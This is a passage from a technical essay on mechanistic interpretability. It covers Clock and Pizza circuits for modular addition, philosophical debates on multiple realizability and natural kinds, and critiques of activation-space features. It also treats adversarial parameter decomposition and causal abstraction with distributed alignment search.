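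Zhong and colleagues defined "Pizza" by its output pattern rather than by the circuit that produces it, so the term groups circuits by behaviour. They proved that the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ appears in any symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of the two inputs, and the trained network used a more complicated method than the two absolute values in step 3.

### What does the nonlinear layer compute?

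Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, looked more closely at how constant-attention networks double the angle. This is the work on trigonometric integrals that Chan contributed to, and on Chan's spectrum of features it lies closer to computational primitives than the four steps above. Each neuron in the MLP block has its own phase $\phi$, which shifts the angle to which it responds most strongly. Its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. Adding up the contributions of many such neurons approximates an integral:

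$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the total area of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3 to 5%.

This changes the stated mechanism but not the result of the step. Removing one of the neurons involved should badly distort the doubled angle if the network computed step 3 with a few absolute values, but should make little difference if it approximates an integral with a hundred or more neurons at each frequency.

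The details of the integral may not matter much either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained two-layer networks still answered perfectly when the researchers replaced ReLU with various other functions. The replacements seem to need an even component, a part that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Squaring, for example, is even and doubles angles exactly, because $\cos^2 t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2t$. The waves needn't be smooth, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that very wide networks can also solve the task with square waves.

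Yip and colleagues also found that the label "Pizza" depends on which part of the output one examines. The Clock formula fitted the logits of their supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). But the Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85) for only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value component of ReLU.

The difference comes from a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. It adds a positive multiple of $-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c)$ to the logits, which helps most when the two inputs are nearly opposite. If the multiple is 0.4, the Pizza scores in the table above become 0.60, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.40, so they no longer fall to zero and vary much less with the difference between the inputs. The network therefore contains the Pizza computation but has outputs close to the Clock formula, and someone who classified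 it by its outputs alone could mistake it for a Clock network.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number below 91 that fits both results.

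The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors that give useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 5, for instance, 0 and 12 are neighbours because 5 × 12 = 60, which is 1 more than 59. A neuron at this frequency that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 12 and 47, and somewhat less to 24 and 35. Neurons at other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency.

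A few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random and

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$. Here $n$ is the modulus and $m$ is the number of frequencies. With $n=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies suffice. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs. Replacing neurons with fitted sine waves also preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

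This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but not for a shared circuit. The theorem assumes logits of the Clock form, without the factor that distinguishes Pizza. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits may be very different, and compare them to two programs that both use breadth-first search, which explores a network level by level, but store the list of places to visit differently.

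### Treating neurons as a group

Some of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that Clock and Pizza networks have topologically and geometrically equivalent representations. They studied all the first-layer neurons with the same main frequency as one object. Each pair of inputs gives one point, whose coordinates are the numbers entering these neurons, so with $p=59$ there are 3,481 points.

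In their model, the number entering a neuron is $\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

Every neuron in the group then receives a mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. Plotted as points for every pair of inputs, these quantities fill a disc. If the network had already completed Clock's second step, the points would lie only on the rim. Examining neurons one at a time would not reveal this difference, because a single neuron supplies only one number for each pair of inputs.

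Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one group from each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They also found mostly discs in the first layers of newly trained networks, using a topological method that distinguishes a circle from a disc by detecting the hole in the circle.

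If the two phases are independent, the points instead lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases also solves the task as its width grows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side. They include these networks in the same family because the torus can be flattened into the disc. Yet under the 2023 tests, such networks would count as Clock, since their outputs depend little on the difference between the inputs.

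Calling Clock and Pizza equivalent overstates the evidence. Neurons in ordinary transformers had unequal phases somewhat more often than those in the other kind of network, and some also carried a signal that depends directly on the sum, as in the Clock algorithm. The main text calls the two kinds of network nearly the same, but an appendix calls the difference in their gradient symmetry "very strong". The two kinds overlap on this measure, so it can't classify every network. A shared shape in one layer doesn't establish that later layers use it in the same way.

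### When to split a kind

Philosophers have faced a similar question about minds. If pain depends on one kind of tissue in people and another in octopuses, it is multiply realised, meaning that different physical kinds can produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out Hilary Putnam's argument that some mental kinds aren't identical to any one physical kind, because they are multiply realised and a multiply realised kind can't be identical to any one of the physical kinds that realise it.

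Modular addition can't be identical to the Clock algorithm, since a table of answers would also compute it. It is harder to say whether Clock and Pizza are two realisers or one realiser described in two ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, most theorists treat such questions as empirical, and early critics of Putnam's argument doubted that the supposedly different realisers had nothing in common. The two 2025 replies to Zhong and colleagues make the same kind of objection.

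Jaegwon Kim held that multiply realised kinds aren't proper scientific kinds, which *Emergence Unscathed* disputes. If a kind's realisers have different causal powers, what scientists learn from one may not hold for another. Rosenberg (2001) expects that in the long run, multiple realisers in nature will differ in ways that matter causally.

Neuroscientists often split a kind when they find that it has separable realisers. They distinguish declarative from procedural memory because damage to one part of the brain can destroy the ability to recall facts and events but leave the ability to learn skills intact. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) argues that separable realisers don't always require a split. The constant-attention network is a possible example. It answered 33% of sums correctly with one of its main circles and 91% with three. The circles are separable,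 but each supports the same steps at a different frequency, so it would be odd to say that the network has three kinds of addition.

On the homeostatic property cluster view, a natural kind is a set of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that mechanisms alone don't settle where to split kinds, because convention still plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a series of blog posts, quotes his point that people can lump or split the same kind differently depending on which mechanism they consult.

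The standard definition of a mechanism doesn't settle which level of detail to use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, quotes an influential version, on which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from start to finish. "The MLP block doubles an angle" and "512 neurons add up thin rectangles" can both describe a mechanism in this sense. One can therefore argue, with Craver, that the right level of detail depends on what somebody wants to explain.

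Realists can reply that our purposes determine which question we ask, but not its answer. De Canson defends such a view of diseases in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. A disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together because an underlying mechanism produces them, and they would still occur together whatever doctors wanted to explain. *In Response to Craver* bases its reply partly on Sydney Shoemaker's theory that a property's causal powers make it the property it is. Applied to circuits, this theory implies that two circuits that respond differently to the same intervention are of different types.

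### Lumping and splitting Clock and Pizza

On the purpose-based view, a researcher who wants to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus should treat Clock and Pizza as the same mechanism, because the number grew roughly logarithmically in both. The same grouping would mislead a researcher who wants to predict which sums a network will get wrong if it loses all but one circle. They would expect the same pattern of errors in both networks, but only the Pizza network's accuracy depended on the difference between the inputs.

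A realist could accept both results and say that Clock and Pizza are two real kinds within a broader one, the kind that adds by comparing positions on several circles. But it is unclear where to stop splitting kinds. Sager and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. The networks used the same periodic computation, but the effective number of neurons in the layer studied varied from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Networks that spread the computation across more neurons were more robust to random deletion of neurons, while more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast. If every causal difference defines a separate mechanism, the distributed and concentrated networks have different mechanisms, and eventually every trained network has its own.

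Sager and colleagues say these networks share one algorithm but have different circuits, which seems sensible as long as it's clear what the algorithm predicts. Their tests ruled out Pizza's output pattern. But the networks had no attention, so the tests don't show that the networks multiply coordinates, as the original Clock network was said to do. Separately, more than one circuit may fit the same evidence even after researchers agree on the level of detail.

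In practice, the dispute about realism matters less than whether people who call two circuits "the same mechanism" say which predictions should carry over from one to the other. For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock account to a transformer that does modular multiplication by adding exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 3 is $3^1$, so their product is $3^3 = 6$. Grouping this transformer with the addition networks should help predict how it combines the exponents, but not which numbers are neighbours on its circles, because the exponents put them in a different order.

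Claims about a single model are easier to test because different tasks may share the same parts. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP block for ordinary sums, for finding the month six months after August and for finding the day five days after Wednesday. If these tasks share one mechanism, ablating those neurons should impair all three. The model must still convert August into a position among the months and convert the result back into a name, and those steps could differ from the ones for weekdays.

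## Can features be defined by mechanism from the start?

Most of the methods described so far group activations, latents or examples first, then test whether each group shares a mechanism. Some researchers instead try to start by dividing a network's weights into mechanisms, and then treat features as whatever those mechanisms read and write. They do this partly because they doubt that any dictionary of directions for an activation could match the units a network computes with.

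### The fat giraffe

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, is willing to assume that every feature is a single number that one can read from an activation along some direction. It doesn't follow that the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

Bushnaq's example is a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of only 50 dimensions. The 50 directions that span this space are attributes, such as size and furriness, and each animal is a mixture of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to retrieve facts about giraffes. Others read the attribute directions, for instance to predict that a furry animal could be a problem for people with allergies. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, even though the animal features alone add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute features alone.

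A version with two attributes, height and weight, shows the difficulty. Let the giraffe direction be $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is also the activation when the text mentions a giraffe. A circuit that reads the giraffe direction receives $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, while circuits that read height and weight receive 0.8 and 0.6. A dictionary with those three strengths would reconstruct the activation as

$$1\,(0.8, 0.6) + 0.8\,(1,0) + 0.6\,(0,1) = (1.6, 1.2),$$

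which is twice what it should be. Halving the strengths corrects the sum, but then none of them equals the number that a circuit reads. In a graph of this dictionary, the giraffe circuit would get 0.5 of its input from the giraffe entry, 0.32 from height and 0.18 from weight. In the full example it would have connections to all 50 attributes, and a circuit that reads only size would have connections to a thousand animals.

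Neither list describes a fat giraffe well. Using attributes takes 50 numbers, and using animals takes a giraffe, a little hippopotamus and corrections for the other ways hippopotamuses differ from giraffes. The short description, "giraffe, plus some extra weight", combines the two lists. The network here also uses both lists, in different circuits, whereas the network in the example of eggs and cubes used only colour and shape, and the list of four types was a redescription.

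Some readers replied that the attributes are the real units, and that "giraffe" is just a common combination of them. They said this model can't represent a giraffe apart from its attributes, or tell a giraffe from a rabbit if both have the same ones. Bushnaq accepts the first point but only part of the second. The model can't give a rabbit arbitrary values for its attributes, but it can add a few attributes to the rabbit direction, and circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond. Bushnaq also points out that some circuits depend on the giraffe direction in particular. Describing such a circuit as 50 separate connections would hide what it does, just as describing a network neuron by neuron hides what the network does. Bushnaq expects the problem to remain even if half of the dimensions identify the animal independently of its attributes.

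The example shows that a model's features need not form a dictionary, but not how often this happens. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are very common, because a language model contains many circuits and there is little reason to expect them all to use the same set of directions.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a broader case in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in one layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. Some of their examples resemble the coloured shapes and tiled curves discussed earlier.

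Activations can contain patterns that the model ignores. Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although the points $(x, y)$ in the training data always lie on a complicated curve. Its activations will also lie on a curve, and an SAE will divide that curve into pieces even though the model doesn't use it. In Llama, by contrast, moving along the curve for days of the week changed the output smoothly.

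There is some evidence that text alone can supply much of what SAEs seem to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well automatic descriptions fitted the latents. The random models had learned nothing, so high average scores don't show that an SAE has found features a model learned to compute. Individual latents may still differ between trained and random models, as they seemed to when Bricken and colleagues shuffled a transformer's weights.

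Computing a function also produces variation in the activations that later layers don't use. Suppose ten ReLU units together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the one combination of them that gives the answer. The ten activations vary in other directions too, and examining them alone gives no basis for preferring the direction the next layer uses. In a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, the unused directions could still correlate with recognisable tasks, so they might look interpretable.

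Sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because which description is sparser depends on the data. When each picture contains one colour and one shape, a dictionary of combinations, such as "blue square", needs one active latent and a dictionary of separate properties needs two. But when three colours and three shapes are active together in every combination, the dictionary of combinations needs nine active latents and the dictionary of separate properties needs only six. An SAE would therefore tend to learn a different dictionary in each case, even if later layers read colour and shape separately in both.

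Critics replied that researchers can check a feature by intervening on it, and that finding the wrong division may do little harm. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", researchers can add the effects of the two latents to get the effect of "red". The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence works for neurons, which represent the activation perfectly. They argued that the whole task is to piece together the model's features from its later computation, so a method that leaves this step to the researcher fails at the task.

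They agreed that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". The argument does show that the activations of one layer can't settle which division the model uses. Methods that use more than one layer can have the same problem. If a layer only rotates the plane that contains the unused curve, a transcoder trained on that layer will still learn pieces of the curve. The weights aren't enough by themselves either, because, as one reader pointed out, two classifiers with identical weights can differ in safety if they receive different kinds of input.

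### Is there a complete list of features?

Bushnaq's example assumes that the model has a definite set of features, even though they don't form a dictionary. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a complete set exists. He argues against the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes with is a linear direction and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a network, and researchers could check a model's safety by going through the catalogue. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions.

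Even if a network computes with directions, they may not have meanings that people can find. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter, which is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A researcher would learn little about the counter from the inputs that activate it, and would have to understand the program first.

Smith also uses an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett against the idea that all knowledge is explicit. Suppose a chess program decides how to move a knight by looking up an internal statement of the rule. Another part of the program must then apply that statement. If that part also relied on a statement, a third part would have to apply that one, and so on. Eventually some part has to act according to the rule without consulting a statement of it. A network's knowledge of how knights move could therefore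 lie in the combined behaviour of many circuits, with no direction that stands for the rule.

Finding a direction for Arabic text doesn't explain how a network recognises Arabic. The network might detect letters of the Arabic alphabet or respond to grammar, which are quite different mechanisms. Smith suggests that circuits may come first, and that features are by-products of some circuits.

This debate is difficult partly because "feature" is vague enough for a defender to broaden it whenever a counterexample appears. Smith admits that vague hypotheses are hard to refute, but later wrote that the original criticism should have been more confident. The argument about chess establishes that some knowledge must be implicit, but not how much. A network could still have explicit features for most of what a safety researcher wants to know.

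### Dividing the weights

If circuits come first, it makes sense to look for them in the weights. Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of parts, $\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$. A part can span several layers, and two parts can share a weight. Quanta Discovery from Gradients also uses weights, but only to compare examples.

Dividing the weights avoids the double counting in the giraffe example. Suppose a weight matrix contains one mechanism that reads the giraffe direction $g$ and writes $u_1$, and another that reads the height direction $t$ and writes $u_2$. Then

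$$W = u_1 g^\top + u_2 t^\top, \qquad W g = u_1 + 0.8\,u_2.$$

Each mechanism receives the number it reads. The two directions overlap, but this is not a problem because the parts must add up to the weights, not the activation.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. They wanted the parts to add up to the original weights, each input to need as few parts as possible, and each part to be as simple as possible. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. They then ran the network with only the parts that contributed most, and trained the parts so that the output matched the original network's. To keep the parts simple, they also added a penalty that favoured parts that read from and write to few directions.

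Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered them with small errors. In one network, single mechanisms spanned more than one layer. However, the method needed a lot of compute because each part was as large as the whole network. It also relied on gradients, which only approximate the effect of removing a part.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the next version, used much smaller parts. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a second network that learned to predict which parts each input needs. To train this second network, researchers weakened the supposedly unneeded parts by random amounts and compared the resulting output with the original output. This worked well on toy networks.

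Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that random weakening was too lenient a test for language models. When they trained a decomposition with random weakening and then searched for a harmful combination, they could make the model's predictions worse than random. Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes this kind of search in training.

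### Rank-one parts and causal importance

The adversarial method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each part $U_c V_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, so it reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can describe mechanisms that work on features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out.

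At each position in a text, a separate transformer gives every part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply each part by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0.3 can have a mask anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and a part with an importance of 0 can be off, fully on or anywhere in between. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The output should stay the same whatever the values of $r$.

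Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. the change in the output when the values of $r$ are random;
2. the change in the output when an optimiser chooses $r$ to do as much damage as it can;
3. the total importance of all parts, $\sum |g|^p$, so that each input needs few of them;
4. a penalty on parts that are important in many places;
5. the size of the remainder.

The fourth term discourages combining unrelated mechanisms in one part. A rank-one matrix can sometimes serve two unrelated purposes, for example by responding to strongly positive values along $V_c$ in one kind of text and strongly negative values in another. Suppose such a part is fully important at eight positions, four for each purpose. Dividing it into two parts would leave the third term unchanged, since $8 = 4+4$. The fourth term is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$ for a part that is fully important at $s$ positions.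 This expression equals 25.4 for the single part and totals $2 \times 9.3 = 18.6$ for the two, so training favours the division.

### Why every combination has to work

Switching off all the unneeded parts together and checking that the output stays the same isn't enough, because two of those parts may cancel each other. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the word "yes", part B subtracts 3, and everything else contributes 2. The score is then 2 whether A and B are both on or both off.

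| Part A | Part B | Score of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 |
| off | off | 2 |
| off | on | −1 |
| on | off | 5 |

Removing both parts changes nothing, so the simple test would count neither as important, but removing either one alone changes the score by 3. If A has importance 1 and B has importance 0, the score can still vary from 2 to 5 as B's mask changes. The score is fixed only if both parts count as important, which seems right because both affect it.

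Random masks can detect this case, but they underestimate how much the score can change. When both importances are 0, the score is $2 + 3m_A - 3m_B$. Random masks change it by 1 on average, but the largest possible change is 3. With 100 such pairs, the random changes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 12, while the largest possible change is 300.

The stricter test also prevents wrong splits. Suppose a single weight of 2 doubles a number, whatever day it is. A spurious decomposition could have one part with a weight of 2 for Mondays, another with a weight of 2 for Tuesdays, and a third with a weight of −2 that is never important. The weights add up to 2, as they should, and every output is correct when only the important parts are on. But the test also allows unimportant parts to be on. On a Monday, adding the Tuesday part quadruples the number, and adding the third part instead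 makes the output 0, so the decomposition fails.

Bushnaq and colleagues generalize this example to a decomposition with a separate part for every text in the training data. Such a decomposition is a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set for a second input, the two sets together should still work on both.

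### The parts of a small language model

In their main experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, then decomposed 24 of its weight matrices. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position, 205 parts, about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

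The table gives the model's next-token prediction loss without the remainders. The last column gives how much of its training, as a share of the total, the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Which parts are on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
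| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small differences in loss matter, because the last column shows that a model can lose most of what it gained from training while its loss rises by only 0.2 or 0.3. Random masks, which leave the supposedly unneeded parts about half on, give a lower loss than switching those parts off, so the parts must contribute something.

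The decomposition did much worse when the researchers searched longer for harmful masks. They measured the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A uniform guess over all 50,277 tokens would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, the altered model was therefore much worse than a uniform guess, even though the search could change only parts that the method rated as at least partly unnecessary.

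Some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add a random disturbance of 0.01 or −0.01 to a score. Together they typically change it by about 1, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones changes it by about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call all those parts important, so they consider complete robustness too strict. To stop the search from exploiting random disturbances in individual texts, they made it use the same values of $r$ for all 128 texts in a batch. The severe failures still occurred, so such disturbances probably don't explain all of them. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined safely.

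The evidence on feature splitting is more encouraging. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (a different threshold from the one used for the 9,972 above). Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. The stable count suggests that the method doesn't produce narrower parts just because more are available, though it doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones.

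The comparison with transcoders on accuracy is less clear. Under the usual training methods, the parts gave a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders to match the model's output. However, those transcoders did well mainly on the test they had been trained for.

### What the stricter test changes

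The method can find mechanisms that cross the boundaries between a model's components. In the second layer, one part that helps form queries and another that helps form keys work together in several attention heads at once to direct attention to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the interaction between the two parts, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Treating each head as a unit would have wrongly split this mechanism.

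The stricter test can also make a circuit much larger. After an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that preserves this prediction. They found that 14 parts were enough when they switched off all the others, but they needed 158 when an adversary could turn the others on or off.

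The 14 parts include some important ones but leave out much of the computation. In the original model, removing a group of attention parts in the second layer reduced the probability of the closing bracket to 1.5%. Removing the same group from the 158-part circuit reduced it to 2.1% under adversarial masks. But when the researchers switched off everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at almost 100% without that group. The simpler test would have made the group look unnecessary, although the model's prediction clearly depends on it. The faithfulness scores discussed earlier also neutralise everything outside a circuit in a single way, so they could miss parts for the same reason.

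To test whether the parts are useful for changing a model, the researchers edited one by hand. They found a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, and mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects.

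The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had a few parts devoted to them, so the edit is a favourable case. It is also stronger evidence about what the edited part responds to than about what it originally did, because the edit replaced the part's output and would have worked with any equally accurate emoticon detector.

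### Judging importance by the output

Parameter decomposition comes closer to the mechanism definition than methods that group activations, because it divides the weights into parts and tests those parts by intervening on them. In the leap-year network, changing the divisibility check would not affect the answer for 1996, and changing the stored answers would not affect the answer for 2096. The method could therefore separate two mechanisms that produce the same word.

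The method still decides whether an input uses a part by checking whether the output stays the same, and this behavioural standard can miss a mechanism that has a backup. Suppose the refund model, which approves a request for either damaged goods or late delivery, gets a request about a vase that arrived both broken and late. Both mechanisms are active, and either is sufficient. If the method marks only the damage mechanism as important, the model approves the request whatever happens to the other one, so the decomposition passes every test. It would also pass if the method marked only the late-delivery mechanism. Since training favours fewer important parts, the method will tend to pick one, although the model is running both. Bushnaq and colleagues also record how strongly each part responds to the activation, and a researcher could use this to notice the other mechanism.

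The method also depends on a particular idea of simplicity. A mechanism that reads two directions, or has steps in two matrices, must appear as several rank-one parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and that rank and frequency are only substitutes for one.

To reassemble larger mechanisms, they cluster parts that are important at the same positions. They look for the grouping with the lowest cost

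$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of parts in the group. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty for large groups.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so $\log_2 k$ is about 13.3. If two parts are always important together, at the same 100 positions, merging them saves about 1,330 and adds nothing to the penalty. Now suppose each is important at 100 positions but they share only 50. The two separate groups are important 200 times in total, while the merged group is important 150 times. Merging saves $50 \times 13.3 = 665$ but raises the penalty from $200\alpha$ to $300\alpha$, so the method will merge them if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6.

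This groups parts by behavioural similarity, judged by when the model needs each part. It could wrongly merge two mechanisms that are useful in the same places, such as one that closes a quotation and one that starts a new line of dialogue. It could also wrongly split a mechanism whose steps occur at different positions, because it compares importance only at the same position. In induction, for instance, one step processes the earlier occurrence of a phrase and another processes the current one.

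The researchers seldom used the clusters, because most individual parts already made sense to them. Part of their evidence is a test in which a language model has to pick the odd one out from several texts where a part is important and one where it isn't. After they excluded very small importance values, the parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. But this test measures whether the texts resemble each other, which they can do even when the model being studied processes them through different mechanisms.

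## Can experiments show that a group shares one mechanism?

To test whether several inputs share a mechanism, a researcher can propose what the mechanism computes and where in the network it does so, then intervene at that location as the network processes each input. Causal abstraction is the main theory of such tests. Several research groups have shown that a wrong explanation can pass these tests, and that many different explanations can pass for the same behaviour.

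### Causal abstraction

In one sense, researchers already know every causal fact about a neural network, because they have its weights and can compute any activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers lack a simple algorithm that faithfully describes all this detail. A proposed explanation consists of an algorithm whose steps are high-level variables, a location in the network for each variable, and a map from the activations at that location to the variable's values.

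The explanation passes if interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching results. The researcher runs both on a base input $b$. In the algorithm, they replace variable $V$ with its value on a source input $s$. In the network, they replace the activation at $V$'s location $L$ with the one from $s$. With $n$ possible inputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

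$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbb{1}\big[A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

For example, a small network can compute exclusive-or (XOR) from two inputs $a$ and $b$ with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

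It answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher proposes that $h_1$ represents $P$, "at least one input is 1", that $h_2$ represents $Q$, "both inputs are 1", and that the answer is "$P$ and not $Q$". To test $Q$, they take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, $P$ stays true and $Q$ becomes true, so the answer should be 0. In the network, $h_1$ stays at 1 and $h_2$ becomes 1, so $y$ is −1 and the answer is also 0. The network matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs for each of $P$ and $Q$. If the researcher had placed $Q$ at $h_1$, only 6 of the 16 would have matched.

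A perfect score doesn't make the explanation unique. Another algorithm counts the 1s and checks whether the count is exactly one. If the researcher locates the count in both units together, all 16 pairs match again, because the two units make up the complete state and swapping it always gives the source's answer.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread across several units. Suppose the same network stored $u = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$, with its output weights adjusted to match. Neither unit would represent $Q$, but the combination $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ would, because it equals $h_2$. Swapping the value along that direction would have the same effect as swapping $h_2$ in the original network.

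In a large network, nobody can try every direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which replaces brute-force search with gradient descent. DAS changes the base activation $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation and the columns of $R$ are $k$ unit directions at right angles to one another. As the benchmark *MIB* (2025) describes it, training adjusts $R$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the algorithm's. The researcher chooses $k$, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the subspace as well.

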